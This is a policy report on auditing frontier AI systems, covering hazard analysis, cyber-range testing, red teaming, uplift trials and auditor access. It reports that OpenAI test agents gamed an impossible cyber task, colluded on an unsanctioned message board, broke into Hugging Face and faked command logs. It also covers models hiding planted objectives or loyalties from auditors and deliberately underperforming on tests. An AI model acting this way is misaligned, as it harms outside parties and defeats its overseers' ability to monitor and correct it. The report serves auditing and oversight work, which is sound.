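*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The controller may fail to act when it should, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or continue for the wrong length of time. The hospital's agent could leave a crashed records server off, restart a server that nurses are using, install an update before the backup has finished, or keep a server in maintenance mode for too long.

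In the restart, too, every part works as its makers designed it. The agent has to restart the records server to install an update. It checks the monitoring program, which shows no users on the server because the nurses' tablets connect through a second server that the program does not count. The technician never sees the request, because restarting is harmless on most machines and is therefore on the list of pre-approved commands. The agent restarts the server just as the morning medicine round begins.

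The hospital has no check between the agent's command and the server. Repairing the monitoring program would address only this scenario. A stronger control would block every restart of a clinical server unless a standby copy was running, regardless of the agent's assessment. Doshi and colleagues argue that something independent of the agent should enforce such rules, because a rule in the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows it. They also warn against asking people to confirm every action, since people who see too many requests stop paying attention to them.

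A test of the approach used a mathematical model of a calendar assistant that can email colleagues about a rescheduled meeting. Without enforced rules, the analysis quickly found sequences of events in which the assistant leaked private information. With the rules, it found none, and the assistant could still move meetings and notify people. Because the analysis covered only sequences of limited length in a simplified model, it is stronger evidence that the rules are logically sound than that they would work in a real office.

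The hospital's auditor can now test the agent on a copy of the network, with simulated tablets connected through the second server. The auditor gives the agent the same update and watches whether the restart goes through. The agent may behave well that day, so the auditor should also send the restart command straight to the control meant to block it. For the backup constraint, the auditor can take the copy down during a drill and time how long staff need to switch over. The agent might have scored perfectly on a test of its skill at installing updates, but that test would have revealed none of this.

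This example also exposes a gap in the FRONTIER Act's definition. If the outage killed 60 patients, the accident would seem to fall outside the bill's list, because the agent did not help to make a weapon, attack anyone or evade control, and an honest mistake would not be murder. It would clearly count as unintended behaviour under Brundage and colleagues' scheme.

STPA depends heavily on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts could produce different lists of hazards from the same material, and say the method is meant to expose such judgements to checking rather than to remove them. People may disagree even about the losses. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) observes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where everyone agrees what is unsafe, such as an aeroplane crash, whereas people dispute which effects of AI count as harms. The *STPA Handbook* says that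 management, customers or government regulations may define the losses, so a government that commissions an audit could define them itself instead of leaving this to the company or the auditor.

### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor also needs a standard to judge the findings against. A compliance audit checks whether the organisation followed its own rules, and an adequacy assessment judges whether the rules and safeguards are good enough. The hospital's rule was that a technician must approve every command not on the pre-approved list. An auditor checking compliance would see in the logs that a technician had approved every such command, and the hospital would pass. The auditor would have to assess adequacy to question why restarting a clinical server was on the list.

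A frontier developer could pass in the same way. Suppose it promises in its safety framework to delay any model that can guide a novice without error through every step of making a biological weapon. The company tests a new model, finds that it makes a mistake at one step, and releases it. The company has kept its promise, though a model that guides a novice through nearly every step may be very dangerous. Auditing companies against their own rules also creates a perverse incentive, because a company with strict rules has more chances to break them than one with lax rules, and so is more likely to get a bad audit report.

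The U.S. House bill would limit this problem by having the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks. The requirements would have to cover at least how a developer identifies its risk thresholds, tests models against them and decides whether to release a model. But the bill does not specify where the thresholds should be, so a lot would depend on the regulations.

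Compliance audits are still useful because a good framework protects no one if the company ignores it. They are also easier than adequacy audits, because the auditor can compare what happened with a written promise, while an assessor of adequacy has to notice what the framework leaves out. Carlucci and colleagues put together a description of a generic developer from published frameworks, regulations and other public documents. They found someone with authority to widen a model's deployment but no one with matching authority to narrow it. Real companies may well have such a person without saying so in public, but if a company does not, a compliance auditor would have no broken promise to report.

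### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act's standard of adequacy is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The bill gives no formula, but the natural reading is a comparison of expected values. A model would pass if

B > p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + …

where B is the expected benefit, each p is the probability of one kind of catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and each C is the harm it would do.

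Suppose that a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion over a year, and that the only catastrophe it could cause would kill 100,000 people. If the auditor values each life at $10 million, the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the model passes if the probability of catastrophe is below 2% a year. A model with a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people within the year would therefore be acceptable. Many people would reject that result even if they accepted the arithmetic, because the benefits might go mainly to the developer and its customers, while the risk would fall on people who never agreed to it.

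To apply the test, an auditor would have to list the possible catastrophes, estimate how likely and how bad each one is, forecast the benefits, choose a period, and express lives and money in a common unit. Estimating the probabilities is the hardest part. Carlucci and colleagues report that analysts can estimate some risks of cyber misuse because they have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of intelligence about attackers. For loss of control, there is no accepted way to divide the path to disaster into steps, and no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate. If one expert puts the probability in the example at 0.1% and another at 5%, the expected harm is $1 billion or $50 billion, and whether the model passes depends on which estimate the auditor accepts.

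Forecasting the benefits is also difficult. Much of the evidence would come from the developer, which has an incentive to be optimistic. The bill also does not specify whether to count benefits that customers could get from a safer competing model. If they could, allowing this model would add much less benefit. Lesser harms, such as ordinary fraud, do not count as catastrophic risks, so they would enter the comparison only if the auditor subtracted them from the benefits.

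Another weakness is that the test does not require cheap improvements once a model passes. In the example, a $10 million safeguard that halved the 1% risk would prevent $5 billion in expected harm, but the developer could decline to install it because the model already passes. Under a better test, auditors would also check whether any further safeguard was worth its cost. Still, some weighing of benefits is hard to avoid, because a rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably forbid every frontier model, including those that help hospitals defend themselves against cyberattacks.

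### Auditing before the standards exist

Khan objects that proposals for compulsory audits rest on methods no one has yet developed. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Evaluators have not settled on common methods even for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled.

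Khan criticized OpenAI's blueprint partly for leaving "severe risk" undefined. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk, but Khan's criticism about measurement still applies. The bill requires compliance auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", yet Carlucci and colleagues note that general-purpose AI has no established risk-management standard that auditors could accept.

One reply is that licensing lets methods develop through use. Applicants for a licence would propose their own tests and would lose the licence if those tests became obsolete, so Congress would not need to choose a test now and amend the law whenever a new model made it inadequate. Assessors could also try different approaches and learn which ones found real problems.

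The reply is persuasive about methods, but two licensed assessors could examine the same model in different ways and disagree, and a developer would be tempted to hire the more lenient one. The minimum requirements for assessments that the bill calls for could reduce this danger, but the Under Secretary would have to write them with little experience to draw on. The expertise is mostly inside the companies, and Khan warns that whoever defines a benchmark in effect defines what counts as dangerous. Khan would accept technical help from developers, provided that the methods are public, independent experts validate them and a public body makes the final decision.

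Licensing helps less with setting thresholds for acceptable risk. Assessors can learn through practice to estimate the chance of a disaster more accurately, but not how large a chance the public should accept. The bill largely leaves that judgement to private assessors, who compare benefits and risks, although a legislature or a regulator answerable to one would have more right to make it.

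## How do auditors test a system and inspect the company behind it?

To judge whether an AI system is safe enough, auditors need evidence about both the system and the company that runs it. They get most of their evidence about the system from tests. To learn about the company, they read documents and logs, interview staff and study past incidents.

### Fixed sets of tasks

The simplest test is a fixed set of tasks that an auditor gives to every model. In cybersecurity, many of these are "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the flag, as proof. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its tasks by difficulty, from those suited to a technical non-expert to those that need an expert. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview now succeeds at 73% of them, according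 to AISI.

Fixed sets of challenges are most useful for comparing models. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges that used real systems, and the model solved 86, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This is good evidence that the newer model is better at attacking software, but nobody knows how many challenges a model would have to solve to count as dangerous.

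The sets also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench but only 39% on a version that used software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model. The newer tasks may be harder, or the model's training data may have included the older flaws and published accounts of how to exploit them. An auditor can't determine which explanation is right from the two scores alone.

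Even new expert tasks test skills one at a time, but AISI points out that a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether a model can carry out such an attack, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for the model to attack.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers try to rule out the second explanation through capability elicitation, which means giving the model good tools, plenty of time and many attempts.

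The tools a model is given can greatly change its test results. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work, then closed the gap. An auditor who had stopped after the first round would have badly underestimated the other models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation understates the risk. The company sells cyber defence, so it has a reason to warn of danger, but its own ranking illustrates the problem.

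The number of attempts matters too. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company, in 3 of 10 attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0.3, a single attempt fails 70% of the time, so an auditor who ran the test once would probably report that the model could not do it. An attacker who made ten attempts would have a 97% chance of getting in. On a real network the attempts would not be fully independent, because defenders might notice the first one and close the gap.

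Results can also change between versions of the same model. AISI found that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. Auditors therefore have to record which version they tested.

Success on a test proves that a model has the ability being tested. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because other testers or a larger budget might have brought the ability out, and it is weaker still if the model detected the test and underperformed in response.

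### A government test in full: Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range to date. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), staff used it to test whether a model could find its own way into a well-defended company network. They had planted a route for the model to discover in earlier ranges, but not in this one.

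AISI built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, helped to review its security design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no password for it. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section and gave it no further guidance.

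AISI tested three OpenAI models, including a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which it ran from 10 to 13 November.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). During the runs, the models did original security research. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

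Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do. Automated software guarded the machines, but no human or AI defenders responded to alarms. Defenders would have plenty of time to notice a model that spends 15 hours in a network. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' own protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines.

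The router error is the most problematic of these, because it removed a stage of the attack that AISI had meant to test. The range was still difficult, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, presumably with the same error in place. But these runs don't show how often the newer models would have succeeded without the error. AISI could find out by correcting the router and repeating the test.

Other conditions made the attack harder than usual. The network had no staff to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. No human helped the models, and AISI thought that better tools, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could improve the results. However, the network was small and used no cloud services, so the results may not carry over to companies that depend on the cloud.

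AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. That rating applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or that can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy test is strong evidence of the ability to attack from a general goal, but much weaker evidence about real critical systems, because it used only one simulated network.

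Even so, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) argued that progress in frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

The speed of the change is also a problem for auditors. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range with a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time they tried. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that AISI had expected the range to last a lot longer. Now that two models solve Zero Energy every time, its success rates can't show whether the next model is more capable, though time and cost still might.

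Such tests also need to be run somewhere secure. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. An auditor who gives a model hacking tools and an ambitious goal creates a hazard, so the test needs to be watched by someone who can shut it down.

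### Red teaming and tests of safeguards

The public versions of these models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate systems monitor for misuse. Auditors test these safeguards by red teaming, in which experts act as attackers or misusers and look for failures. A red team might agree with the developer on a list of things the model must never do for a stranger, then try any approach it can think of to make the model do them. The team records what worked, how long it took and how much skill it needed.

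A fixed test can only look for failures that its designers thought of, but a red team can discover new ones. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail. If the team finds nothing, the safeguard may be strong, or the team may have been small, hurried or unimaginative. The audit report should therefore state who tested the safeguard and for how long.

After a red team finds a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, the developer can test later models against it. OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra, then used automated red teaming to attack it with new ones. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

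It is less reassuring against a persistent attacker. If 8.5% of attempts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 59% chance of at least one success in ten. In practice, an attacker might do better by learning from each refusal, or worse because OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. An auditor should therefore test the defences together, by attacking for several days from one account and seeing whether the company notices.

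The auditor should also write new attacks, because a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass. Sending harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones is useful too, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on a jailbreak test but be useless to people who defend networks.

### Trials with people

Zero Energy measured what the models could do alone, but AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. For many dangers, such as biological weapons, that help matters more than what a model can do alone, because a person still has to do the physical work.

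Researchers use uplift trials to measure how much an AI model helps people with a task. They divide volunteers at random into two groups and give both the same task and time limit. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use the AI model. Judges who do not know which group a volunteer was in then mark the work. The uplift is the difference in success between the groups.

Suppose each group has 25 people, and 3 succeed with the internet alone and 7 with the model. The success rates are 12% and 28%, so the estimated uplift is 16 percentage points. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +38 points, so the model might more than triple a novice's chances or make no difference. The auditor would need a larger trial, which would cost more and take longer, and the developer might replace the model before the trial ended.

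Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they assign a harmless task that needs similar skills or ask for a written plan. Performance on either may be a poor guide to whether someone could make the weapon. A plan can convince a judge and still fail in the laboratory. Volunteers may also give up sooner than a terrorist would, or know less about how to get useful help from a model. Still, governments want to know whether a model lets more people do serious harm, and an uplift trial measures that more directly than the model's test score does.

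### Documents, logs and interviews

None of these tests can show how a company will use the results, so auditors also examine its records and talk to its staff.

A careful auditor compares the company's documents with each other. The safety framework may require certain tests before a release. The test reports show when staff ran them and what they found, and the minutes of the release meeting show who saw the results. If the minutes record that the release was approved on a Monday and the test report is dated two days later, the company did not use the test to make its decision.

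What people write in documents may differ from what they did. Logs, the records that computers keep automatically, are often better evidence. Auditors can use them to check how often staff overrode a safety filter, or whether anyone opened an alert before closing it. But auditors can rarely tell from logs why staff acted as they did, and logs include only the events that someone decided to record.

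Interviews can fill these gaps. They can also reveal that staff do not know a written rule, as when some British police investigators did not know a rule about face matches. Auditors learn most when they choose the interviewees themselves, include junior staff who do the daily work, and talk to them without their managers. Asking people to demonstrate a task instead of describing it also helps. Employees may misremember, or keep quiet to protect their jobs, so a serious claim needs support from a document or a second person.

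### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

Auditors can investigate actual failures after they occur. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know its agents were doing this, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI, not a government, asked for the outside investigation that followed. It chose METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models and used about $400,000 worth.

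OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid their actions. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs. It also excluded events after 13 July, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems continued past that date.

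The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts. A transcript records one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

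The investigators needed several visits to get a fair sample. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that used the message board but did not join the attack. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader set. To check it, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Other auditors could check completeness the same way, by drawing a sample from one record and tracing it in another.

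The transcripts were too long to read, many running to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading and then checked some of the agents' work by hand. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

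Another concern is that the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for their analysis, and that model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found no sign of deception in its output, but they were not confident that they would have noticed any. Repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have objected to sharing its transcripts with a competitor.

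Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Much of the trouble began with faulty tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the task demands, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to generate the flags, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

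According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. If that had been their only reason, hiding the solutions better might have prevented a repeat. The investigators' account suggests that OpenAI should also remove impossible tasks and stop its agents from communicating without permission.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had tampered with the evidence by making the record show one command while they ran another. The cases investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful deception would have been harder to find. Logs of an agent's actions are much better evidence if the company stores them where the agent cannot access them.

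OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but the investigators said that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. The findings are detailed and often unflattering to OpenAI, which is good reason to trust them on the questions they cover.

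Wijk and colleagues do not explain why OpenAI failed to notice or stop the agents sooner. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company looked into that itself and hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication and did not check its claims.

### Inspecting how the company makes decisions

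The main model in the break-in was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A law requiring tests only before release would not have covered it. An inspection of the whole company can examine such models and the decisions about how to use them.

There were warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack began, a model gained administrator access to the software system that later hosted the main board. An inspector would want to know whether anyone noticed these events at the time, whom they told, and who could have halted the July test. If an engineer had seen a message board in May and told a manager whose job was to finish the tests on schedule, the hazard would lie in the reporting line, where no test of the model could have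 revealed it.

To find such problems, an inspector can start by asking who can stop a release. The safety framework may name the head of safety, but the inspector also asks the head of safety, the product manager and an engineer separately. If they give three different answers, nobody may act in an emergency. If they all name the head of safety, the inspector looks for a release that person has delayed. If there is none, there may have been no reason to delay one, or the test results may always arrive the night before a launch. In that case the head of safety has little chance to use the authority, because stopping the launch so late would embarrass the company.

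AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra until 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. OpenAI itself rated the model as "Critical", so AISI's results probably did not surprise the company. An inspector would still ask which executives saw those results before the launch, and what result would have made them postpone it.

Inspectors can use an unannounced drill to test escalation, the passing of a warning to someone with the power to act. They could send a realistic alert on a Saturday night and time how long the company takes to shut down the agent. In the Hugging Face case, the agents found a way to extract data from the company's servers early on 11 July and were running their own code there by the afternoon, so waiting until Monday to discuss a weekend alert would be far too late.

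Small incidents are also useful evidence, because they show how staff respond before anything terrible happens. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep systematic logs of incidents in which agents misbehave, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. An auditor could then trace several minor incidents in the log from the first alert to the repair, and would have reason to be suspicious if a company that runs thousands of agents had an empty log.

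Organisational inspection has its own weaknesses. Staff can rehearse their answers, and a manager who stops an agent in a drill may hesitate when a real shutdown would cost millions of dollars. Inspectors also can't calculate the probability of a disaster from a weak reporting line. Even a well-run company may not know what its model can do.

Companies also change, so Brundage and colleagues recommend thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. For things that change from day to day, they recommend automated monitoring. They also want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a finding that the night-shift manager can shut down any agent would lapse if the company abolished the night shift.

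## How much access does an auditor need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. The investigators at OpenAI could work out why its agents attacked Hugging Face because they could read the agents' reasoning. They could not run the main model, so they could not test whether it would do the same again.

### The ladder of access

Suppose a developer says that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon. An auditor with access only to the public product can test this by asking for such help. If the request is refused, the auditor learns what an ordinary customer would get that day, but can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter, or whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

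The next level is black-box access, usually through an interface that lets the auditor's own software send inputs to the model and read its outputs. The auditor can ask thousands of questions, repeat each one and compare several versions of the model. This is enough to check a claimed refusal rate.

To find out what information the model can provide, the auditor needs a version without safeguards. AISI used such versions for its Zero Energy tests. The auditor can use the results to estimate how much damage the model could do if someone got past its safeguards or stole it.

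A low score on a hazard test could be misleading if the model deliberately underperformed. An auditor who can see the model's reasoning may find that it identified the test and answered badly on purpose. Finding no sign of this is weaker evidence that the model did its best, because the written reasoning may not include everything that affected the answer.

White-box access lets an auditor examine the model's internals, including its weights and its activations, the values it computes while processing an input. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further, to test a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge. If the model is fine-tuned on a few harmful examples and then gives detailed and accurate answers that the examples did not contain, the knowledge was still in the model.

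Training records let the auditor search for documents that the developer says it excluded, or for test questions whose answers the model may have memorised. Records of computing power help the auditor check whether the developer has shown it all its important models. If the developer's computers did far more work than those models required, there may be another model that the auditor has not seen.

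The highest level of access is to company documents and staff, which the auditor needs to check claims about how the company makes decisions. An auditor can have this level without the lower ones, because a company may share its files without giving access to the model's internals.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside audits of leading models were voluntary and mostly black-box, and some companies wanted to keep them that way. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google had said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

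A main argument for giving auditors more than black-box access is that a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A black-box auditor can prove that a failure exists by finding an input that causes it, but cannot prove that no such input exists. Some failures occur only in response to nonsensical-looking strings of characters that a person would be very unlikely to try.

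White-box access makes the search for inputs that cause bad outputs more efficient. The auditor can calculate the gradient, which indicates how small changes to the input would make a bad output more or less likely, and use it to choose the next attempt instead of guessing. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, but some methods work around this. Attackers can benefit from these methods without white-box access to their target. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who had developed them on open models and then tried them on the closed ones.

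Casper and colleagues also argue that a model's internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect examples in which it doesn't, but a white-box auditor can train a classifier, a simple program that sorts data into categories, to predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is probably not using that information. This is better evidence than a list of examples, although the classifier may have failed because it was too simple.

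Black-box access also has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an audit because it gives direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. The same black-box test works on models with quite different designs, and black-box access carries less risk than deeper access. These advantages are consistent with the main point of Casper and colleagues, who wanted deeper access in addition to black-box testing.

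### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers can measure the value of access by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors with different levels of access to find it, without telling them what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a test in which four teams audited a model trained to pursue a hidden objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The result favours deeper access, but with only four teams it could partly reflect differences in skill. It also does not show how much the weights and the training data each helped.

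In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger exercise with an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty, in copies of an open model. They taught each behaviour through either sample conversations or invented documents that described it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and training against confession.

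The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right, and did 16 runs for every combination of model and tools.

| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus plain text for the model to continue, written by a second AI model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus openings for the model's replies, written by a second AI model | 51.6% |
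| Chat, plus a tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most effective tools were black-box, but they helped only when a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone. Much of the improvement therefore came from using the same access more skilfully. Still, public chatbots do not usually let customers bypass the chat format or write the start of the model's reply, so an auditor would need a special interface to use these techniques.

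White-box tools helped less than one might expect from Casper and colleagues' argument. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, even the best black-box tools helped little.

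These results do not settle how useful internals would be to a team of human specialists, because the agent had a limited budget and could not fine-tune the model or search its training data. The results do suggest that governments should not assume an audit was thorough just because the auditor had access to the weights. A clean black-box result is not very reassuring about a well-hidden flaw either. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers planted a loyalty that black-box methods failed to detect if the auditors did not know whom it served.

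### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how far the auditor relied on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Time and typical access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, visible reasoning, filters that can be switched off, some documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | Achievable |
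| 2: moderate | At least several months; partial access to internals, samples of training data and logs, records of decisions, interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to all models and training data, authority to examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
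| 4: very high | Continuous; records that reveal tampering, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | No one has found an entirely new way to cheat or an unknown weakness in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

How an auditor checks a developer's claim that it tested a model properly before release depends on the level of the audit. At level 1, the auditor reads the test report, interviews a few key people and runs some separate tests. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests, checks the records of the release decision, and confirms that customers are getting the model that was tested. At level 3, the auditor follows the release decision as it happens. At level 4, several independent teams check the claim, allowing for the possibility that the developer forged its records.

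Audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but probably not deliberate fraud. At level 3, an auditor could detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. But when the stakes were very high, this would still not be enough for someone convinced that the company would take any chance to cheat. Level 4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it might one day be needed to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

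They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits, along with an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They set the dates for levels 3 and 4 on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon.

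By one very uncertain estimate, a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small for a company that the FRONTIER Act would class as very large. A shortage of qualified auditors, or a company's reluctance to open its systems, is likely to be a bigger obstacle than cost.

### Protecting what the auditor sees

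Companies have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so theft of the weights from an auditor's laptop could lead to the harm the audit was meant to prevent. An auditor who works for several developers might pass one company's methods to another. A version of the model without safeguards may produce dangerous instructions, and an account of how the auditor got past a filter would help criminals. Privacy law can restrict access to training data, and export controls can restrict what foreign nationals may see.

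Most of these concerns are reasons to control how an auditor works rather than to refuse access. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor run analyses on them through an interface. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor might reconstruct the weights by combining certain results, so someone has to settle disputes about individual requests. A company could also give the auditor a mock model and mock data for developing tests, then run the finished tests on the real ones.

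Auditors can examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Confidentiality agreements with real penalties also help prevent leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

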